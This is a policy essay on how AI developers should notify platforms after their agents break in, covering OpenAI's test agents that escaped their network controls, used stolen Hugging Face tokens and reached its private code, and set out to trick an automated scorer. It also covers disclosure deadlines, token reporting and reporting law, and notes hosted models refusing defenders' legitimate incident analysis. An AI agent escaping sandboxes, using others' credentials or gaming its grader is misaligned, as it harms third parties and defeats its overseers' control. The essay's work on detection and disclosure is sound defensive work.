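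OpenAI and Hugging Face had less than 44 hours to prevent the download. In that time, OpenAI would have had to notice the theft, identify the owner of the credentials and send a warning, and Hugging Face would have had to act on it. Acting on a warning can itself take longer than 44 hours. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, took more than 48 hours to cancel cloud keys and other secrets after someone outside the agency warned that they had leaked. CISA blamed the complexity of its systems and admitted that it could handle such alerts better. If Hugging Face had been equally slow, the code would still have been downloaded even if the warning had arrived at 05:04 on 11 July.

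Pausing the runs quickly would have helped more than notifying Hugging Face quickly. If OpenAI's new monitors had been running and had flagged the stolen credentials at once, OpenAI would have stopped the runs by about 06:04, allowing 30 minutes for an alert and 30 for a decision. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server ten hours later, at 16:07. With the earlier pause, OpenAI would still have had to warn Hugging Face about the stolen credentials and the flaw that exposed them, but not about 41 compromised servers.

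### A duty to look

If the deadline for notifying a platform starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that checks less for incidents gets more time. Anthropic wrote to its victims three days after finding the incidents, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

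The duty to notify should therefore come with a duty to detect. For any test with reduced safeguards, the operator should watch the runs live and search their records within a day for outside systems and unfamiliar credentials. The clock for a notice should start at the first alert that points to an outside system. If it starts only when managers finish their analysis, they can extend the deadline by taking longer. The clock should also run through weekends, because in July OpenAI's agents took only a weekend to get from the first of Hugging Face's secrets to its private code.

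An operator can test its detection by placing a fake credential for an outside service where agents will find it, then timing how long staff take to react when an agent uses it. OpenAI plans similar tripwires, along with automated probes that check whether its controls work. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. It blocks an attempt to break out of a test before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. When the block works, the agent never reaches a platform, so nobody has to send a notice.

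### Indicators, logs and leftovers

After the first messages, a platform needs evidence it can search for, such as addresses, file names and account names. Security teams call these indicators. Anthropic gave PyPI's team indicators from its incident, which would let them look for related uploads.

*Swarm traces* shows how much an attack can leave in public. OpenAI's agents used a link-shortening service to create almost a million short links to get around limits on their internet access. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The researchers followed the chains and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. They told Hugging Face on 21 September. Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials and had copies of the same code from its own investigation, but it didn't know about this set of links, which had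 been public for more than two months.

Cancelling the credentials limited the harm. Still, strangers assembled the list from public scans, when OpenAI could have done it more easily from its agents' records. After giving notice, the developer should therefore list every outside location where its agents left material and include any keys to encrypted files. The researchers could read some of the agents' files only with keys they found in other chains of links. The operator should also share its gateway logs for the affected period, after removing entries that concern other organisations.

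### Who should see agent traces

An agent's execution trace shows what its task was and why it chose a target, which logs of network requests don't show. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted the agents' full execution traces and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the demand for traces as part of his call for "radical transparency".

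In a CBS interview covered by The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*, Delangue later called for a law requiring companies to disclose their agents' cyberattacks along with the traces, meaning what the engineers asked the agents to do and the steps the agents then took. Investigators could use the traces to tell human error from a system fault or a problem with the model, and other companies could learn from the failure. A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in June would require reports within seven days, but they would go to the US Commerce Department, so the bill would not by itself get a warning to a platform.

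The case for sharing traces with the victim is strong. Hugging Face had its own log of what the agents did on its servers, but it couldn't see the task they had received or the messages they exchanged. A victim can also check a trace against its own log and ask about any gaps. Publishing full traces is harder to justify, because a raw trace may contain working attack methods, test answers and other victims' secrets.

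These interests require different versions of the same record. The victim should get the parts about its own systems within days, including any stolen data it needs to identify. Independent investigators should see the full record under supervision. Wijk and colleagues worked this way on OpenAI's premises, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. METR has since argued that investigators need complete transcripts or environments, need to interview staff, and need to be able to run the models themselves. The Decoder adds that narrower first investigations could give other parties basic facts sooner.

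The public can get a redacted version. Swarm traces published its dataset on 25 September, four days after contacting Hugging Face. The researchers removed credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as well as user and repository names at the company's request. They withheld anything they hadn't decoded. So a small team could prepare tens of thousands of records for release in days, although full traces also contain the model's reasoning and would take longer to check.

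### Giving defenders access to capable models

Hugging Face's investigators tried to use hosted AI models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines.

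OpenAI then added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. It announced this on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after Hugging Face described its analysis. The access could help Hugging Face strengthen its defences, but it came too late for the first reconstruction of the intrusion. It also doesn't extend to other companies' models. PromptArmor, a security vendor, notes that such programmes often leave out a provider's newest models, and that Anthropic's covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5.

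Platforms that agents often reach should apply for access to a model with fewer safeguards before they need it. The provider then has time to check who they are, because an attacker could pose as a victim to get access. Providers could also promise a decision within an hour to organisations that receive an incident notice, since the developer that sends the notice knows the recipient is a real victim and can vouch for it.

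Even with such access, a platform may not want to upload its stolen credentials and logs to the company whose agents took them. Hugging Face advises testing a capable model on one's own infrastructure before an incident. This avoids both the refusals and the uploads, but a small package registry may be unable to afford the hardware. A developer whose agent caused the damage could pay for rented machines that the victim controls, which would be a more modest version of Delangue's request for computing power.

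### OpenAI's planned protocol and the questions from IAPS

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The protocol will set severity levels and the response each one requires. Possible triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another organisation's security controls. The protocol will also name the teams that must take part and clarify who decides on steps such as pausing a test or coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

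Those two words leave open the most important decision, which is whether to notify the platform at all. OpenAI could have had this protocol in May, recognised that its agents were writing to Hugging Face with six strangers' tokens, and still concluded that a notice wasn't appropriate. OpenAI could easily fix this by requiring a notice within a set time for each severity level that involves an outside system, and having a senior manager record the reason for any exception.

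*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), proposes that Congress ask when and how OpenAI notified Hugging Face, whether it had rules on reporting to affected parties, and whether it followed them. OpenAI's August report gives the dates but doesn't explain what rules on notifying victims applied in July. Casar asked Anthropic a similar question about protocols and wrote in September that the company had not fully answered it.

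Another of the memo's questions would be useful to ask every year. Covino and his co-authors would ask each developer how often its internal agents had exceeded their authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. If developers separately reported the events that touched outside systems, anyone could calculate the share that led to a notice. A company with many events and few notices would have to explain its standard for when a notice is appropriate.

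Covino and colleagues also propose a common format for security alerts about agents, and an exchange through which model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents. A common format would help small platforms most, since they can't learn a different format for each developer. The exchange would need to include code hosts and registries, because limiting it to model and cloud companies would leave out many of the organisations that agents affected in 2026.

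### Confidentiality, liability and false alarms

One incident can have several victims, so a notice to one may expose another. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face on 12 July that the attack was coming from a Modal customer's sandbox, it would have revealed that customer's open endpoint before anyone had closed it. The developer can usually avoid this by giving each recipient only what concerns its own systems. But Hugging Face would have needed the sandbox's address to block it. Then the developer should share the address, leave out the customer's name and call the cloud provider at the same time.

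Legal exposure is a more serious deterrent, because the victim could use a notice as evidence in court. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the notice to facts, and platforms could agree in advance not to treat a prompt notice as an admission, but neither step eliminates it. Staying silent is also risky. Victims and outside researchers uncovered several of the 2026 cases on their own, and a developer that knew and said nothing will look worse than one that gave notice early.

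A premature notice can lead a platform's staff to investigate a problem that doesn't exist, and after a few of these they will respond more slowly to the next notice. Developers therefore have good reason to label each statement as confirmed or suspected, and to withdraw a mistaken notice as soon as they learn it is wrong. The risk of a false alarm does little to justify waiting when an agent may still be inside a platform's systems.

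## Disclosing vulnerabilities and exposed credentials that agents find

When an agent breaks into a system, the agent's developer may learn of a flaw that many other systems share. An incident notice goes to the victim, but details of the flaw have to go to whoever can repair it, which may be a software company whose own systems the agent never accessed.

### From discovery to publication

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how researchers and vendors handle such flaws. The usual sequence is:

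1. The finder reproduces the flaw and checks that an attacker could use it.
2. The finder works out who maintains the faulty code. If the maintainer doesn't answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can try its own contacts.
3. The finder sends a private report with the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw.
4. The finder sets a date for publication, or the two sides agree on one.
5. The vendor writes and releases a fix, and customers who run their own copies install it.
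6. The vendor or the finder publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw.

A vulnerability can be disclosed publicly before it is fixed if the vendor misses the deadline. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on disclosure, describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it sets no deadline. By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

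Without a deadline, a vendor can leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely while others discover it. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, reported that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another released updates twice as regularly. The team chose these examples itself, but its deadlines were credible because it granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

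### Why deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets publication at 90 days after the report and shortens this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the 30-day rule, a fix released on day 47 would arrive 17 days after attackers could read about the flaw.

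Silvanovich argues that AI has made secrecy less useful. Several people may now find the same flaw, and attackers can study a fix to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. She therefore treats the time between a fix and an attack as close to zero. For example, JFrog published an advisory on 28 August for a flaw in Artifactory, its package-mirror software. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities five days later, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). The notice does not connect this flaw with OpenAI's tests.

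Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reports ahead of more serious ones. They also warned that a vendor with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages. It will still make exceptions, including for flaws already under attack, which Google generally handles within seven days, and occasionally for hardware.

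### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers vulnerabilities in open-source software and in closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels findings that came from AI and includes a possible patch where it can. Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days.

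OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is looser. It covers flaws that OpenAI finds while reviewing open-source and commercial software or using other companies' products. A security engineer reviews each report. OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date, and it may publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor isn't acting, or publication is essential to protect others.

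| Policy | Normal deadline | If attackers are using the flaw | Full details after a fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | No fixed extra wait |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days under Google's general policy | At the normal deadline |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for others | 7 days | Generally 30 days after the fix |
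| OpenAI | None | May publish | No fixed wait |

Anthropic's normal deadline is 90 days until the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains the change much as Silvanovich does: models can help write fixes, and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

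Anthropic also said that some serious flaws were past its existing 90-day deadline and still unpublished. It gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline that the finder doesn't enforce puts little pressure on vendors, though publishing a large number of unfixed flaws at once would also have been risky.

In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI defended its open-ended disclosure timelines because it expected AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could need more time and closer collaboration to fix. That is a good reason to grant extensions, but it doesn't justify having no default date. Waiting also gives attackers more time if other people's models can find the same bug.

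Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Project Zero's Silvanovich sets one deadline for all flaws because severity affects how much harm an attack would do, not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws. Its approach suits volunteer projects better, since a maintainer with little free time needs to know which report to read first.

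Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy clearly covers flaws that an agent finds by breaking into a live service, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, where they used flaws in systems they had no permission to test. Anthropic's policy requires permission for closed-source software, and OpenAI's refers to "internal usage" of outside systems, which doesn't fit an intrusion well. When a service runs on its owner's machines, no customers need time to install a fix, so the developer should describe the flaw in its first incident notice, without waiting for the review it would give an ordinary report.

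### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

OpenAI reported a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, its package mirror, to JFrog on 6 July. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but from 8 July agents used another unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws immediately. JFrog released fixes, protected its cloud customers itself and told customers with their own installations to upgrade. The paper also says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't specify which event that was. A system with every available patch can still be open to a flaw nobody has reported.

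The JFrog advisory that appears to match the 6 July report is dated 27 July, 21 days later. JFrog published an advisory on 12 August for another flaw, which agents had used from 9 July. As coordinated disclosure, the July report went well, because JFrog got prompt notice and its customers got a fix and an advisory in less time than any of the normal deadlines in the table allow.

None of this warned Hugging Face. A 30-day deadline counted from 6 July would have expired on 5 August, a 45-day deadline on 20 August and a 90-day deadline on 4 October. Even the seven-day rule for flaws under attack would have allowed silence until 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and two days after agents took the first production secrets.

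Faster publication would have helped little, because Hugging Face had no reason to connect a flaw in another company's package mirror with its own security. It needed to know that agents trained to hack, with their normal safeguards off, had taken over a system that was supposed to limit their internet access, and that the tests were about to restart. That information is about OpenAI's agents, so it wouldn't belong in a report on JFrog's code. JFrog couldn't have passed on a warning either, because it knew which companies used Artifactory but not which websites OpenAI's agents might visit.

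OpenAI's disclosure policy lets it share findings with bodies that analyse or distribute vulnerability information, such as government response teams. The policy doesn't mention platforms that an agent might attack next. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for security work, at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic began letting partners share findings with outsiders in May, including regulators and open-source maintainers, if they followed responsible disclosure.

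A warning can be useful without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publish the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a fix. A similar notice for OpenAI's report would have appeared by about 13 July. It could have alerted other users of Artifactory, but it would have been too late for Hugging Face and wouldn't have mentioned agents.

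OpenAI could have sent the platforms its agents were most likely to visit a message like this on 6 July:

> AI agents in one of our security tests took control of a system that restricts their internet access. We have closed the routes we know about and will resume testing tomorrow. If you see an intruder looking for solutions to ExploitGym or CyberGym, call this number at any hour.

The message contains nothing an attacker could use against Artifactory, and Hugging Face would have had a phone number five days before the agents reached its production secrets. But someone at OpenAI would have had to judge the takeover serious enough to mention. A rule could leave less to judgement. If agents have got past a barrier between a test and the internet, the operator shouldn't restart the test until it has notified the platforms its agents are likely to seek out.

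### More real flaws than maintainers can fix

In 2025, the main complaint about AI-generated vulnerability reports was that they were wrong. That July, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, wrote that about 20% of the reports curl had received that year were AI "slop". Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Volunteers had to investigate the rest too, and curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

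By 2026, better models were finding many real flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones.

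Anthropic's public dashboard shows what happens to such findings after disclosure. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
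| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and known patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already waiting, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic doesn't know of every fix and maintainers will decide that some bugs aren't worth fixing.

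By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. That rate is far better than for the reports curl was receiving in 2025, but it overstates how useful the findings were to maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the firms checking them. Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

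More accurate reports don't reduce the work of fixing the flaws that are real. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company, heard similar complaints from vendors' security teams, but it also criticised Anthropic's backlog because attackers might find the same flaws before Anthropic reported them. Slower reporting protects maintainers' time, but it leaves them unaware of flaws they might have chosen to fix first.

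Shorter deadlines will make this conflict worse. If a project can't fix a flaw in 30 days, publication gives the details to attackers and other agents before a fix exists. On 19 July, agents that OpenAI was testing retrieved public attack code for a recently disclosed Linux flaw, adapted it and used it to get deeper into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

#### Pacing, patches and money

Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. A sensible batch would group flaws that share a cause, so that one repair could fix several, and list the most dangerous first. Developers should report a flaw that is already being exploited ahead of the others, as Anthropic does. If the project lacks the capacity to sort the reports, the developer can offer to pay someone the maintainers trust to do it.

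A patch saves a maintainer more work than a better description of the flaw does. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes tools meant to help security teams move from finding flaws to repairing them, and patches the company has generated for browsers, operating systems and network software. The maintainer still has to check that a patch closes the flaw without breaking anything else. The developer can shorten that review by including a test that fails before the patch is applied and passes afterward.

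Most of the help AI developers offer maintainers is access to AI tools. Anthropic gives eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra plan and scans some critical projects for free. OpenAI has also planned free scanning for selected non-commercial projects. Scanning produces more findings, so it does little to help a project that already has more than it can handle.

AI developers could afford to pay maintainers to review their reports. If each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports took a maintainer four hours at $100 an hour, the total would be about $2 million. The hours and rate are assumptions, and difficult flaws can take weeks, but even $20 million would be a modest cost for a leading AI company. Developers could pay for each completed assessment, whether or not it confirms a flaw, so that maintainers aren't left unpaid for time spent on the developer's mistaken reports.

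Anthropic's disclosure ledger helps show when the company knew about a flaw. Anthropic publishes a hash of the finding's details before it notifies the maintainer. When it later releases those details, anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the earlier entry. A developer could keep a similar ledger of flaws its agents discover during break-ins, so that victims could check how long the developer had known before telling them.

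### Sending exposed credentials back to their issuers

An exposed credential is much easier to deal with than a software flaw. The company that issued it can usually cancel it at once, without writing a patch or waiting for customers to install one. A 30-day deadline would make no sense, because anyone who finds the credential in the meantime can use it.

GitHub runs a secret-scanning partnership that gets many leaked tokens cancelled without any action by the person who leaked them:

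1. The issuer gives its tokens a recognisable form and sends GitHub a pattern that matches them. Hugging Face's user tokens, for example, begin with `hf_`.
2. GitHub searches public code for the pattern.
3. When GitHub finds a match, its software sends the token and its location to the issuer in a signed message.
4. The issuer verifies the signature and checks whether the token still works. It can then revoke the token and tell the owner.

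The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an OpenAI agent found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face, which GitHub's scanner doesn't cover. Hugging Face could deal with them without a partner, since it hosted the dataset and had issued the tokens. According to its documentation, it scans new uploads with TruffleHog, a tool for finding secrets, and sends an email alert when the scan finds a working one. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why these 14 still worked.

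An email alert may not reach a token's owner, because someone who compiles a dataset from other people's files can upload tokens that belong to strangers. Hugging Face can look up the owner of any token it has issued, so it could revoke an exposed token immediately and notify the owner directly. Revoking a token may break the owner's software without warning, but if the token can write to repositories, that is usually better than leaving it usable by anyone who downloads the dataset.

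Developers could report tokens in the same way. A developer that scans its run records for tokens could use patterns supplied by issuers and send each match to the issuer over an encrypted connection. In this case it would have worked as follows:

1. The agent posts the 14 tokens on the message board on 10 July.
2. OpenAI's scanner recognises the `hf_` prefix and sends the tokens to Hugging Face, with the address of the dataset.
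3. Hugging Face revokes them, tells the 14 owners and removes the tokens from the dataset or blocks access to it.

Revoking the tokens within minutes would probably have cut off the agents' access to these accounts before they reached Hugging Face's production secrets early on 11 July. It might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents could have looked for other exposed tokens. OpenAI's agents had already found seven in May. Alerting OpenAI's staff could have done more, by giving them a reason to stop the runs that evening.

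The scanner shouldn't test whether a token works, because each test uses an account without its owner's permission. The agent did this on 10 July when it checked that the accounts had write access. The issuer can look the token up in its own records instead. Token reports don't need the human review that vulnerability reports do, because the issuer can dismiss a false match with one automatic lookup, while a false vulnerability report can take up a volunteer's afternoon.

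Pattern matching misses ordinary passwords, which have no fixed form, and can't help with issuers that don't accept automatic reports. In both cases, the developer has to write to the service's security contact. Secrets taken from inside a company's servers belong in an incident notice, because the company has to revoke them, replace them in every program that uses them, and find out how the agent got in.

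### Reporting flaws to AI developers

Outsiders also need a way to tell developers about flaws in their models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that channels for reporting AI flaws lag well behind those for software security. The paper proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that would pass reports to every company affected. The centre matters because a technique that makes one company's model misbehave often works on other companies' models.

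Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Platforms would need to take part too. For example, a package registry might notice that agents from several developers respond to a refused upload by trying another account. It could report this once to a shared centre instead of finding a contact at each company.

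OpenAI now pays for some reports of this kind. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* describes a safety bounty for reports of agents being hijacked by text an attacker has planted, for example on a web page. To qualify, the hijack must work at least half the time. The programme can also accept reports of other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI has a separate security bounty for flaws that give users access beyond their permissions.

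These bounty programmes suit researchers who can repeat an experiment. A platform that has been attacked usually can't reproduce the agent's behaviour, because it has neither the prompt nor the test environment and may not know which model was involved. Some of the worst behaviour is also rare. Anthropic's break-ins happened in a tiny fraction of its test runs, so a requirement to reproduce a flaw half the time would exclude almost anything like them. Developers should accept a platform's logs as enough evidence to open an investigation, and reproduce the behaviour themselves. OpenAI has a separate route for reporting security incidents, which suits platforms better than a bounty.

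Outsiders who report flaws also get worse terms than developers set for themselves. In its HackerOne bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone that a flaw even exists until it confirms in writing that they may. When Anthropic reports a flaw in someone else's software, it sets the publication date itself. A platform that found a dangerous flaw in an agent and followed the bounty rules could not warn other platforms, however long Anthropic took to respond. Anthropic could let outsiders publish after the same 30 or 45 days it gives vendors, and let them warn other likely targets sooner.

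Platforms may also have trouble learning about flaws that others have reported. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Most of its models run on those servers, so a security team that relies on CVE lists could miss a flaw that makes a hosted agent dangerous to the team's site. When such a flaw affects outside services, developers could publish a short advisory listing the dates, the products involved and any signs a platform could look for in its logs.

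## What laws and contracts require

When OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, no reporting law clearly required it to. Several laws require companies to report security incidents or dangerous behaviour by AI models, but legislators mostly wrote them for companies that suffer a break-in or make a product that hurts someone. A developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's systems fits neither description well.

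### Who has to report what

The table covers seven sets of rules that could apply. The GDPR is the EU's data-protection law, and the UK has kept its own version. NIS2 is the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, and CIRCIA is the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The law firm HSF Kramer sets out the European statutory duties in its analysis of the July incident.

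| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports | Who receives it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | The organisation that controls the data | Data-protection authority | In force |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a company in a covered sector | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report within a month | That company | National response team or regulator | In force through national laws |
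| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | The same | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Developers that signed | The same | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 |
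| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | Frontier developers | New York State | Takes effect in January 2027 |
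| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | That company | CISA | Binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect |

None of these rules requires a developer to notify a platform its agent broke into. The closest duties require a breached company to notify its own customers. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data for another company must notify that company of a breach without undue delay. NIS2 requires covered companies to warn the users of their services where appropriate. California's data-breach law requires a business that holds someone else's data to tell the owner immediately. Legislators had little reason to require intruders to report break-ins, since intruders were usually criminals.

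A developer could acquire its own GDPR duties if an agent brought personal data back to the developer's systems. But it would owe those duties to regulators and the people the data describes, so it might still not notify the platform.

### Applying the rules to OpenAI and Anthropic

If Hugging Face already knew that personal data was involved when it cut off the agents on 13 July, its GDPR deadline fell on 16 July, the day it announced the intrusion. On that day it was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. HSF Kramer notes that a company can report first and supply the details in stages. Hugging Face is based in the United States, but the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Whether it had to report depends on whose data, if anyone's, was in the systems the agents reached.

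Whether a victim's legal duty to report a breach ever begins can depend on the developer's voluntary notice. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its agent accessed several hundred rows of a real company's database. Anthropic has not said where the company is or whether the rows described people. If they did, the company had the duty to report, but it had not noticed the break-in, so its 72-hour deadline would have started only when Anthropic wrote on 27 July. A victim that Anthropic couldn't reach had no deadline running.

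The same records can also be covered by one jurisdiction's law but not another's. California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). All of that is personal data under the GDPR, but California's breach law generally covers a name only when it is combined with something more sensitive, such as a social security number or medical information.

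Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify as harm to property, or as a fundamental-rights matter if it exposed personal data. The code of practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. Reports to the AI Office aren't normally public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

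The American state laws have a narrower trigger. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

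In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion met all of these conditions. Investigators have since found that the agents wanted to trick the automated scorer, which strengthens the case for deception. But the agents discussed their plans openly on a message board that OpenAI could have read. The catastrophe condition is still the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody. A developer also has to settle all these questions before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to give regulators the facts they need to answer them.

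### Whose access it is when an agent enters

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A victim can sue under it if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. California's equivalent, the CDAFA, applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access.

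The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) is an early appellate ruling on how these laws apply to AI agents. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine and includes an optional agent that can shop. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Amazon had told Perplexity, both before and after Comet's release, to keep its agents out of the store. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a User-Agent string that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it.

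Amazon won an injunction at first. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March, relying on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures. That company had kept sending messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook ordered it to stop.

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the agent is a tool. The user accesses Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges also applied the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for having helped Perplexity get in.

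Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case continues in the district court.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide what they are. The judges found no access by Perplexity, so they did not decide whether any access was authorised. Amazon's warnings and the missing User-Agent string would matter most to that question. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

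The result in Amazon's case over Comet depended heavily on where the software ran. The judges expressly declined to say what would happen if a company controlled its agent in a way that amounted to entering the platform's servers. ChatGPT Agent contacts platforms from OpenAI's own machines. A platform would have a better argument against a hosted agent like this than Amazon had against Comet.

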